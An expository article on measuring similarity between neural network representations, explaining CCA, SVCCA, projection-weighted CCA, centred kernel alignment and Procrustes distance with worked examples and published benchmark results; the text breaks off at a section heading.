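# Comparing the representations of many neural networks: the limits of pairwise measures such as SVCCA and centred kernel alignment

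## What does it mean to compare the representations of neural networks?

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units (also called neurons), and each unit computes a single number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. Together, a layer's activations are the network's representation of the input at that stage. Comparing representations means measuring how similarly two networks, two layers of one network, or a network and a brain represent the same inputs. Machine-learning researchers do this mainly to find out whether separately trained networks arrive at the same internal solution. Neuroscientists use related methods to compare brain regions, individuals and species.

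Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked in *Convergent Learning* whether different modern deep networks learn the same features, either individually or in groups that span similar spaces. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) then introduced singular vector canonical correlation analysis in *SVCCA*, and Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. These are two of the best-known measures, and each takes the activations of two networks on the same inputs and returns one number.

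### Activations as a table

Suppose two image classifiers are given the same five pictures, and the layer being compared has only two units (real layers often have hundreds). The activations of network A then form a table with five rows and two columns. This table is the representation matrix, which has one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of d units. The other columns below give three possible versions of network B, each made from A by a simple change.

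| Picture | Network A | B: A's units swapped | B: A rotated | B: A's second unit stretched tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 10, 5 | 5, 10 | 2, 11 | 10, 50 |
| dog | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 6, 8 | 10, 0 |
| frog | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 3, 4 | 5, 0 |
| truck | 20, 15 | 15, 20 | 0, 25 | 20, 150 |
| ship | 20, 10 | 10, 20 | 4, 22 | 20, 100 |

Each row of the matrix can be read as a point, which gives five points, one per picture, in a space with one axis per unit. Raghu and colleagues use the columns instead. They treat a unit as the list of its responses to the whole set of inputs, and a layer as the space that those lists span. Both readings are in use, and they describe the same numbers.

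The rows line up because both networks were given the same pictures in the same order. These inputs are all that the two matrices share by construction, and the choice of inputs can change the result. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained some networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and others on the same photographs with randomly permuted labels, which a network can only memorise. At the output layer, the memorising networks looked nearly identical to one another on the training pictures but not on test pictures. The networks trained on true labels looked nearly identical to one another on both.

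### Why units have no fixed position

Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, does not change what the network computes. A unit's position in the list therefore has no meaning, and the columns of the two matrices do not line up. Yet subtracting the swapped version of B from A cell by cell gives a distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) of about 23, compared with a length of about 37 for A's own matrix. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, make the same point for a layer of any size, noting that reordering the units leaves an intuitively identical representation at a non-zero distance from itself.

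One remedy is to find the best matching between units before comparing them. Li and colleagues tried one-to-one, one-to-many and many-to-many matchings. But networks trained from different random starting weights may not have units that correspond. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on the same toy problem and plotted their most active units, which looked quite different. But the directions that SVCCA extracted from the two layers, each a weighted mixture of units, were almost the same up to a change of sign. They also found that 25 such directions preserved nearly all the accuracy of a 512-unit layer in an image classifier. Much of what a layer encodes is evidently spread over many units, so a measure that matches only single units can miss a good deal of agreement.

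### What a measure should ignore

Every measure therefore reflects a choice about which changes to a representation do not matter. A measure is called invariant to a kind of change if making that change to either matrix leaves the score the same. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists six kinds of invariance. In the table below, R is the representation matrix.

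| Change that the measure ignores | New matrix | What the change leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | RP, with P a permutation matrix | each unit's responses; distances and angles between inputs |
| Rotation or reflection | RQ, with QᵀQ = I | distances and angles between inputs |
| Uniform rescaling | aR, with a > 0 | angles, and the ratios of distances |
| Adding a constant to each unit | R + 1bᵀ | distances between inputs |
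| Any invertible linear map | RA, with A invertible | the space that the units' responses span |
| Any invertible linear map plus a constant | RA + 1bᵀ | the spanned space, after centring each column |

A measure that ignores only the order of the neurons treats network A as equal to the swapped version of B, but not to the rotated or stretched versions. A measure that also ignores rotations treats the rotated version as equal to A too. Rotation preserves distances, so in A and in both of these versions the cat is 5 units from the dog and about 11 from the ship. A measure that ignores every invertible linear map treats even the stretched version as equal to A, although stretching puts the cat about as far from the dog (50 units) as from the ship (51).

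There is a reasonable argument for treating two representations as the same whenever an invertible linear map turns one into the other. The next layer begins by multiplying the activations X by a matrix of weights W, so replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the network's output unchanged. Raghu and colleagues favoured this broad invariance for such reasons. Kornblith and colleagues object on two grounds. The first is a theorem that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any measure with this invariance gives the same score to all representations of full rank. With five pictures and five units whose responses are linearly independent, some linear map turns any such matrix of responses into any other, so every network would look identical. The second is that training depends on scale. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along the directions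 in which its inputs vary most, and networks trained from different starting weights tend to agree on their high-variance directions. A measure that ignores stretching does not take this agreement into account.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" recommends measures that ignore only rotation and uniform rescaling. It tests this advice on ten convolutional networks (a common design for images) that differed only in their starting weights, by matching each layer of one network to the most similar layer in another. Centred kernel alignment picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time. The average correlation from ordinary canonical correlation analysis, which ignores every invertible linear map, did so 1.4% of the time. The gap was much smaller in Transformers, the design behind most language models, where all the measures did reasonably well. The results therefore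 support ignoring only rotation and uniform rescaling, but they don't show that ignoring all invertible linear maps always fails.

A measure that ignores rotation can ignore too much. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations in which an axis has a meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright"; rotating the space destroys that meaning. In a convolutional layer, the units form a grid over the image, and a measure that allows any rotation of them treats a spatially scrambled pattern as equal to a coherent one. Williams and colleagues therefore propose a distance that allows rotation among the channels at each grid position but allows only shifts across the grid. They also found that the estimated distance takes more inputs to stabilise when the measure ignores more kinds of transformation.

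The most permissive measures ignore every invertible change to a representation, linear or not, as mutual information does. Kornblith and colleagues reject mutual information for comparing representations because it is the same between any two layers of a network whose layers are all invertible. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) makes the general point that similarity depends on which maps one allows, so two representations that differ under a rigid comparison may coincide under a more flexible one.

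### Similar inside, similar outside

Networks can also be alike in their outputs, which is called functional similarity. For classifiers this is easier to measure, because column c of the output table holds the score for class c in every network. The measure should not be invariant to reordering these columns, because it would then equate a classifier that labels every picture "cat" with one that labels every picture "dog".

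Networks with very different hidden representations can produce the same outputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives an exact analysis of this for a two-layer linear network, where an input x has the hidden representation h = W₁x and the output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation from h to Qh but leaves the output the same for every input. There are also optimal solutions that no such replacement produces. In a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy, the researchers chose an optimal solution whose hidden representations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant.

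That freedom shrinks when a solution must meet further conditions. Among the solutions with the smallest weights, the training data determine all the similarities between the representations of inputs, so these representations can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues also show that a network must use task-specific representations to be robust to noise in its weights, but not to be robust to noisy inputs or to generalise well. Their simulations of non-linear networks are consistent with these results. So when trained networks have similar representations, something besides their shared task has probably constrained them.

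Almudévar and Ortega prove that similar representations guarantee similar function, under a strict definition of similarity. They call two representations Z₁ and Z₂ of an input X similar when neither holds any information about X that the other lacks (I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0). Any label that is a function of the input can then be recovered equally well from both. The converse is false, because two networks can agree on the labels while discarding different irrelevant details. Braun and colleagues hold that the same representations can support different functions. The two claims are compatible because Almudévar and Ortega assume a perfect readout, while Braun and colleagues consider the output weights that a particular network has.

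Model stitching tests the function of internal representations by feeding the output of one network's early layers through a small trained map into another's late layers and checking whether accuracy survives. Almudévar and Ortega point out that success in one direction proves little about similarity. Any layer can be stitched into the next, because the network already computes the required map, but stitching in reverse can fail if that computation discards information. More generally, Klabunde and colleagues advise against expecting scores that compare representations to correlate with scores that compare outputs. The only firm inference is that if two networks' outputs differ greatly and the final layer alone cannot explain the difference, their representations must differ at some layer.

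### From two networks to a family

Researchers seldom care about one particular pair. They train or collect many models and ask about the lot.

Researchers often want to know whether all the models in a group share something. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks on true labels and groups of five on random labels, then measured the pairwise distances between their representations. In the early layers, networks trained on true labels were about as similar to one another as networks trained on random labels were. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were closer together, while those that had memorised random labels were as far from one another as from the networks trained on true labels.

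Comparing many networks can also show which ones form groups. In a larger experiment, Morcos and colleagues compared 200 networks of identical design and found five clusters, which corresponded to the learning rate (the size of the steps taken in training). In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) computed SVCCA and CKA scores for every pair of recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, and found that the networks clustered by architecture on each of three tasks. Such comparisons may reveal unusual models too, as one of the five clusters that Morcos and colleagues found was far from the other four.

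People also ask which inputs the models represent differently. Two classifiers may represent animals similarly but vehicles differently, and a single score for the pair cannot show this. Klabunde and colleagues describe a measure that keeps this detail. It rotates one matrix as close as possible to the other, then computes the cosine of the angle between corresponding rows. This gives a score for each input, but still compares only two models at a time.

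The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. M models form M(M−1)/2 pairs, so ten models give 45, the 48 mouse brain regions that Williams and colleagues studied give 1,128, and 200 networks give 19,900. If each model has L layers and any layer may correspond to any other, every pair of models needs L² comparisons, so ten models of ten layers need 4,500. Williams and colleagues also analysed 2,000 artificial networks at five layers each. Matching every layer with every layer of every other network would take almost 50 million comparisons, and matching only corresponding layers would take almost 10 million. Each comparison also takes computing time. For example, finding the best rotation between two matrices with n rows and d columns takes time on the order of nd² + d³.

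Faster computers can deal with the arithmetic, but the mismatch between pairwise measures and questions about a whole group is harder to remove. Whether ten networks share a direction depends on all ten matrices together. Each of the 45 pairwise scores uses only two of them, and nothing in the definition of a pairwise measure guarantees that the 45 scores together answer the question. Klabunde and colleagues define a representational measure as a function of two matrices, note that this is the standard setting, and observe that the most direct way to score a group is to average over its pairs. (Measures of output similarity more often take several models at once.) In *Multi-Way Representation Alignment*, Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026) find that most methods for translating between models are also pairwise. These methods fit a separate map for each ordered pair, and nothing ties the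 maps to a common reference.

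## How do SVCCA and CKA turn two sets of activations into one number?

SVCCA and CKA both start from two representation matrices, X and Y, whose rows correspond to the same inputs. Both centre the columns by subtracting each unit's average response. SVCCA then matches directions in one network with directions in the other and averages the correlations. CKA instead measures how similar the inputs are to one another within each network and compares those similarities across the two networks.

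SVCCA and CKA can give very different scores to the same pair of networks. In a simple example, networks X and Y have two units each and process the same four pictures. In both networks, the first unit responds strongly to whether the picture shows a cat or a car. The second unit responds weakly to colour in X and to the direction the cat or car is facing in Y.

| Picture | X, unit 1 | X, unit 2 | Y, unit 1 | Y, unit 2 |
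|---|---|---|---|---|
| black cat facing left | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| white cat facing right | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| black car facing right | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| white car facing left | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

X and Y have two columns each, all built from three patterns of response. Pattern a = ½(1, 1, −1, −1) separates cats from cars, b = ½(1, −1, 1, −1) separates black from white, and c = ½(1, −1, −1, 1) separates left from right. The patterns are centred, have length one and are uncorrelated with each other. X has the columns 3a and b, and Y has the columns 3a and c. Linear CKA scores this pair 0.99. SVCCA scores it 0.5 at its usual setting and 1.0 at a looser one.

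### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, finds the combinations of units in one network that correlate best with combinations of units in the other. A list of weights u turns the columns of X into a single column Xu, and weights v do the same for Y. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation that any choice of weights can reach:

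ρ₁ = max over u and v of corr(Xu, Yv)

The second correlation is the highest among combinations that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and each later one is the highest among combinations uncorrelated with all earlier pairs. If the smaller layer has d units, this gives d correlations between 0 and 1, in descending order.

There is a direct way to compute them. Let the columns of E be an orthonormal basis for the space that X's columns span (uncorrelated columns of length one), and let F be the same for Y. Every combination of X's units that has length one takes the form Ep, where p also has length one, and every such combination of Y's units takes the form Fq. Their correlation is pᵀ(EᵀF)q. The largest value this expression can take is the largest singular value of EᵀF, and the other singular values are the remaining canonical correlations. (A matrix's singular values are the factors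 by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular axes.)

In the example, E has columns a and b, and F has columns a and c. EᵀF therefore has a 1 in one corner and 0 everywhere else, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0. The usual summary is their mean, (ρ₁ + … + ρ_d)/d, which is 0.5 here. Kornblith and colleagues also consider the mean of the squared correlations, ‖EᵀF‖²/d, where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. In this example, the mean of the squared correlations is also 0.5.

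The factor of 3 cancels. E depends only on the space that X's columns span, and multiplying X by an invertible matrix leaves that space unchanged. CCA is therefore unaffected by any invertible linear map of either network's activations. Because the activations are centred, it is also unaffected by constants added to the units.

### When units outnumber inputs

Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a similarity measure is invariant to any invertible linear transformation, it gives every full-rank representation the same score once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, whether or not the network has learned anything. In symbols, suppose s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for any invertible A. If X and Y are both n by d matrices of rank n, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

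To prove this, we add d − n rows to X to make an invertible square matrix X′, which is possible because the n rows of X are linearly independent. We do the same to Y to make Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and X′A = Y′. The top n rows of this equation are XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Centring lowers the threshold by one, because n centred responses have only n − 1 independent directions. With the four pictures, three linearly independent units are therefore enough. If X had the columns 3a, b and c, and Y had a, 50b and 2c, all three canonical correlations would be 1.

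The scores become unreliable well before that point. Two subspaces with d₁ and d₂ dimensions in a space of n − 1 dimensions must share at least d₁ + d₂ − (n − 1) dimensions, so two unrelated layers of 512 units, compared on 1,000 inputs, will have at least 25 canonical correlations of exactly 1. CCA needs many more inputs than units, which can be impractical for convolutional networks. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid has 65,536 units, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Kornblith and colleagues remark that it would be odd for a measure to need more examples than the network was trained on.

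The theorem does not apply to measures that ignore only rotation and uniform rescaling. These measures can still distinguish two networks by the relative distances between the activations for different inputs, however many units the networks have.

### SVCCA step by step

SVCCA puts a filtering step in front of CCA. The full procedure is as follows.

1. Centre the columns of X and Y.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition X = USVᵀ. The columns of U are uncorrelated patterns of response across the inputs, and the squared singular values s₁² ≥ s₂² ≥ … give the variance that each pattern accounts for.
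3. Keep the first k patterns, where k is the smallest number for which s₁² + … + s_k² reaches a set share of the total, usually 99%. Do the same for Y, which may keep a different number.
4. Run CCA on the patterns kept.
5. Average the correlations: SVCCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_m)/m, where m is the smaller of the two numbers of patterns kept.

In the example, each network has a variance of 9 along its first direction and 1 along its second, so pattern a accounts for 90% of the total variance. A 99% threshold keeps both directions in each network, and the score is the plain CCA average of 0.5. An 85% threshold keeps only a, and the score is 1.0. However, in their appendix, Raghu and colleagues add up the singular values rather than their squares. Pattern a then accounts for only 75% of the total, so an 85% threshold would keep both directions.

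Raghu and colleagues added the filter because they found that many low-variance directions are mostly noise, and CCA weights all directions equally. In their example, layer A has 50 dimensions and layers B and C have 200 each. Both larger layers contain A's 50 dimensions, but the other 150 are noise in B and useful directions in C. CCA returns 50 correlations of 1 whether A is compared with B or with C. If the noise has low variance, the filter cuts B down to 50 directions and leaves C with 200. The final average is still 1 in both cases because it is taken over the smaller set of directions, so the difference shows only in the number of directions kept.

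Filtering also changes which transformations SVCCA is invariant to. Its score stays the same under rotation and uniform rescaling, but under other invertible linear maps it stays the same only if they leave the retained subspace unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues therefore do not class SVCCA as invariant to all invertible linear maps.

Convolutional layers also require a choice about how to handle spatial positions. To compare the same layer in two networks, Raghu and colleagues treat each position as an additional input, which leaves one column per channel. Positions in different layers have no natural match, so to compare different layers they make every channel at every position its own column. The resulting matrices are huge, but applying a Fourier transform to each channel breaks the covariance matrix into small channel-by-channel blocks, one per frequency, which makes an exact calculation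 feasible. The proof of this block structure assumes that the dataset contains every shifted copy of each image, although ordinary photographs come close to the same structure.

### What the 2017 paper used SVCCA for

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA mainly to follow training. In a plain convolutional network and a residual network (in which layers also pass their input forward unchanged), they compared every layer at several points in training with every layer of the finished network. Layers settled into their final form in order, starting near the input, except for the very top ones.

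This suggested a method called Freeze Training, which saves computation by freezing the layers one at a time during training. In a network of L layers, layer l is no longer updated after a fraction l/L of the training time. In curves averaged over ten runs, the method also appeared to improve accuracy on new pictures.

The training plots also show that SVCCA mostly ignores the scale of individual units. Batch normalisation layers rescale each unit separately, but their SVCCA similarity to the layers before them was almost perfect. It fell slightly short because rescaling changes which directions make up 99% of the variance.

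Another experiment compared the layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the network's output score for a single class. The network became sensitive to fire engines earlier than to four breeds of dog. The dogs formed two pairs of similar-looking breeds, and the curves within each pair nearly coincided. Raghu (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA*, also plots the best-aligned directions of two CIFAR-10 networks against the pictures sorted by class. The directions follow the class boundaries. For example, one pair of directions has negative values for one class.

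Keeping the first 20 SVCCA directions of a layer preserved more accuracy than keeping 100 of its individual units, so each of those directions must draw on several units. Raghu and colleagues also compressed networks by projecting successive top layers onto their leading directions. In one case they reduced each layer to 0.35 of its original size with hardly any effect on performance. These findings support using SVCCA to find useful directions, but they are not evidence that its averaged score ranks pairs of networks correctly.

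### Projection-weighted CCA

Morcos and colleagues objected to the averaging because a plain mean treats every canonical correlation as equally important, and they suspected that some directions matter much more than others. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end and found that many of the correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had converged best by the midpoint of training remained stable, while the 100 that had converged worst quickly lost their correlation with the layer at other times. They concluded that the unstable directions were probably noise.

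Their remedy was a weighted mean. Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical combination of X's units, scaled to length one, and let xⱼ be the responses of unit j. The weight of the i-th correlation is

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

and the score is Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ. A direction counts for more if it accounts for more of the original activations. In the example, h₁ = a has weight 3 and h₂ = b has weight 1, which gives (3 × 1 + 1 × 0)/4 = 0.75.

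Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial layers of 200 units and 2,000 inputs. Some dimensions carried a signal that both layers shared, up to a rotation, and the rest carried weaker, independent noise. As the share of signal dimensions fell, the plain mean increasingly underestimated how much the layers shared. SVCCA did better, and the projection-weighted score hardly changed. The test favours projection weighting somewhat, since the noise had low variance by design, but the researchers point out that noise tends to have low variance in trained networks too.

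The choice of average also affected the conclusions about real networks. The weighted score showed that networks trained on true labels grew more alike in their final two layers, but the plain mean did not. The weighted score also showed that groups of wider networks converge on more similar representations than groups of narrower ones. Across these networks, the distance between pairs had a correlation of −0.96 with accuracy on test images.

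Projection weighting has two drawbacks. The weights come from X alone, so swapping the two networks can change the score. Each weight is also a sum of absolute overlaps with individual units, so rotating X can change it. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the overlaps and the correlations turns the score into the R² of a linear regression, ‖FᵀX‖²/‖X‖². In the example, a linear function of Y can predict 0.9 of X's variance, so this score is 0.9.

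### Centred kernel alignment

CKA compares tables of similarities between inputs instead of matching directions. The table XXᵀ has one row and one column for each input. Each entry is the dot product of the network's responses to two inputs, and is large when those responses are similar. YYᵀ is the same size, however many units Y has, so one can compare the two tables entry by entry. Linear CKA treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

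For the black cat in the example, the entries for the four pictures are 2.5, 2, −2 and −2.5 in network X, and 2.5, 2, −2.5 and −2 in network Y. Both networks represent the two cats as similar and the cars as very different from them. They differ only in which car is slightly less similar to this cat, and the other three rows follow the same pattern. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the products gives 81. Doing the same for each table with itself gives 82, so the cosine is 81/82, or about 0.99.

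The same number can come from the columns. The sum of products between the two tables equals ‖YᵀX‖², which is the sum of squared dot products between every unit of X and every unit of Y. This gives the formula that researchers usually compute:

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Divided by (n − 1)², the numerator is the sum of all squared covariances between the units of the two networks. This sum is the simplest case of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring statistical dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt norms*, introduced for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. The general version replaces dot products with a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs and behaves like a dot product in a larger space of features. If K and L are the two tables of kernel values, then

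HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)²

where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ does the centring and tr adds up the diagonal entries. For sufficiently flexible kernels, a true value of zero implies that the two sets of variables are independent. With the linear kernel, it implies only that no unit of X is linearly correlated with any unit of Y.

HSIC depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation in X quadruples it under the linear kernel. CKA removes this dependence by normalising:

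CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

Kornblith and colleagues took this formula from earlier work on learning kernels, and the linear version is older still. It is identical to the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier described in 1976 and brain researchers have used to compare series of scans. The RV coefficient extends the squared correlation between two variables to two sets of variables, whereas SVCCA extends the correlation itself, so scores from linear CKA and SVCCA are not on the same scale. For two layers of one unit each with a correlation of 0.7, SVCCA gives 0.7 and linear CKA gives 0.49.

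The other common kernel is the radial basis function (RBF), k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²). It falls from 1 towards 0 as two inputs move apart, and the width σ determines how quickly. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs. A small σ makes the score depend mostly on which inputs are close neighbours. In the example, RBF CKA is 0.995 when σ is 0.8 times the median distance and above 0.999 when it is 0.4 times, because in both networks each picture's nearest neighbour is the other cat or the other car. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and used the linear one by default.

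A further formula shows how CKA relates to CCA. Let uᵢ and λᵢ be the variance patterns of X and their variances (the columns of U and the squared singular values), and let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Then

mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / d

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

Both add up the squared overlaps between the patterns of the two networks, but CKA first multiplies each squared overlap by the variances of the two patterns. In the example, an overlap between the leading patterns counts 81 times as much as the same overlap between the weaker ones. Kornblith and colleagues also show that a suitably normalised version of CCA that penalises large weights links the two measures. With no penalty, it equals the mean squared CCA for layers of equal width, and it approaches linear CKA as the penalty grows.

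### One pair of networks, several scores

The table below lists each measure's scores for the example and what the measure ignores. The last column gives the scores after stretching the colour unit of X tenfold, so that X has the columns 3a and 10b.

| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform rescaling | Ignores every invertible linear map | Score | Score after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
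| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | yes | yes | only if it keeps the same subspace | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 85% of variance | yes | yes | only if it keeps the same subspace | 1.0 | 0 |
| Projection-weighted CCA, weights from X | no | yes | no | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.8 of the median distance | yes | yes, with σ set this way | no | 0.99 | 0.14 |

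The score is 0.5 because one of the two directions in each network has a perfect counterpart in the other network, and both directions count equally. This is the relevant score for checking whether the networks carry the same linearly readable information. They don't, because a linear readout of X can separate black pictures from white ones and no linear readout of Y can.

SVCCA gives 1.0 because it compares only the directions that dominate each network's variance, and these are identical. Someone who regards the weak second direction as noise will prefer this score. But whether that direction is treated as noise depends on the choice of threshold, which can't be seen from the final score.

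The CKA score of 0.99 means the two networks arrange the four pictures in nearly the same way, with cats far from cars. A difference that accounts for a tenth of the variance in each network lowers the score by about one hundredth. The projection-weighted score of 0.75 falls in between because it weights each direction by its share of the activations rather than by the square of its variance.

Stretching the colour unit does not change what a linear readout can recover, and mean CCA stays at 0.5. But colour now dominates the distances in X, and linear CKA falls to 0.09. SVCCA with the 85% threshold falls to zero, because it keeps only colour in X and only the cat-or-car direction in Y.

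### Matching layers across networks

We can choose between measures that disagree this much by using the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues, because its correct answer is known. If two networks differ only in their starting weights, layer 4 of one should match layer 4 of the other, for example. The researchers used ten convolutional networks with ten layers each and an average accuracy of 89.4% on CIFAR-10. They left out the output layer, so a random guess among the remaining nine would be right about 11% of the time.

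For the Transformers, they used the encoders of ten networks trained to translate English into German. Each encoder had 12 sublayers, and they took activations at four points within each sublayer for 75,804 word tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct matches. For the Transformers, it shows the lowest and highest percentages across the four points.

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformer encoders |
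|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean of squares | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | not tested |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.4 | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
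| RBF CKA, σ at 0.8 | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

On the convolutional networks, SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA did about as well as guessing. Mean CCA did much worse than guessing, so it must have consistently scored some other layer as more similar. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for SVCCA, and none recovered the order of the layers. Linear HSIC scored only 22.2%, although it differs from linear CKA only in its normalisation. Much of CKA's success here therefore depends on removing differences of scale between layers.

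The ranking was different for the Transformers, where mean CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. This test also had far more inputs than units, as CCA requires. At the fourth point, just after an operation that rescales each unit, linear CKA did better (95.6% against 85.3%). The sublayers differ there in the relative scale of their units, consistently across networks, but CCA cannot detect these differences.

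This "sanity check" is a fairly weak test, since it requires only that the right layer score higher than the wrong ones. A measure can pass even if its absolute values mean nothing, so a success rate of 99.3% does not show that a CKA of 0.9 means "very similar".

Kornblith and colleagues also tested CKA on a network they had made eight times as deep, which lowered its accuracy. CKA showed that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. When they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, the classifier's accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. This supports the CKA result, since it suggests that the later layers were adding little.

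CKA soon became the usual choice. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) calls it the community's standard measure, but also reports two networks with a CKA of 0.97 that differ considerably in which changes to an image they ignore.

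## How far can a single pairwise score be trusted?

A good measure should respond to differences that change what a network can do and ignore differences that don't. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) call these properties sensitivity and specificity, and test projection-weighted CCA, linear CKA and Procrustes distance for both. Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after rotating one representation matrix as close as possible to the other. For centred matrices with Frobenius norm 1, its square is 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗, where ‖M‖∗ is the sum of M's singular values.

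### Different seeds and deleted directions

The specificity test used pairs of BERT models (language models with 12 layers of 768 units) that differed only in their random seed. Ding and colleagues compared layer 7 of one model with every layer of both, and averaged the results over five pairs. Under projection-weighted CCA, the two layer 7s were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own network, so changing the seed had a larger effect than changing the layer. Under CKA, layer 7 was closer to the other network's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance fell between these two measures, distinguishing layers only when they were four or five apart.

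For the sensitivity test, the researchers deleted principal components (the variance patterns that SVCCA filters) from BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest. They checked how well a linear classifier could tell positive from negative film reviews using what remained. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted the damage as detectable once the damaged layer was further from the original than the same layer of a network trained with a different random seed.

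| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

A layer can lose more than half of its advantage over guessing before its CKA similarity to the original layer falls as low as that of an intact layer from another training run.

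These results follow from the formulas. Suppose two networks have the same variance patterns but different singular values, sᵢ in one and tᵢ in the other. The squared Procrustes distance is then Σ(sᵢ − tᵢ)², so a given difference counts equally in weak and strong patterns. CKA weights patterns by variance, so differences in the weak ones barely change it, and CCA is unaffected by differences in singular values. In the four-picture example, the unshared direction lowers the Procrustes similarity ‖XᵀY‖∗ by a tenth and CKA by a hundredth.

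Both tests assume that networks with different seeds are essentially the same, which is not always true. Ding and colleagues therefore built a second set of tests based on measured behaviour. They took the most accurate representation in each collection as a reference, then checked whether representations further from it also differed more in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

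| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT seed and layer | question answering, linear classifier | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT seed and layer | film reviews, linear classifier | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT seed and deleted components | film reviews, linear classifier | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT fine-tuning seed | sentences built to defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
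| BERT pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonym stress test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| BERT pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | number stress test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Image network seed | corrupted photographs | 0.060 | 0.041 | not computable |

CKA does best when depth varies, and projection-weighted CCA does best when the researchers delete components. Procrustes distance is never far behind the better of the two. In the fourth row, accuracy on the unusual sentences varied a good deal with the fine-tuning seed, and the measures tracked this variation using only ordinary sentences. Some of CCA's sensitivity to the seed therefore reflects real differences in function, which qualifies the result of the first test. In the last three rows, however, no measure is much use. Two networks can have similar scores on familiar data and still differ in how they handle unfamiliar data.

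### Moving a few points

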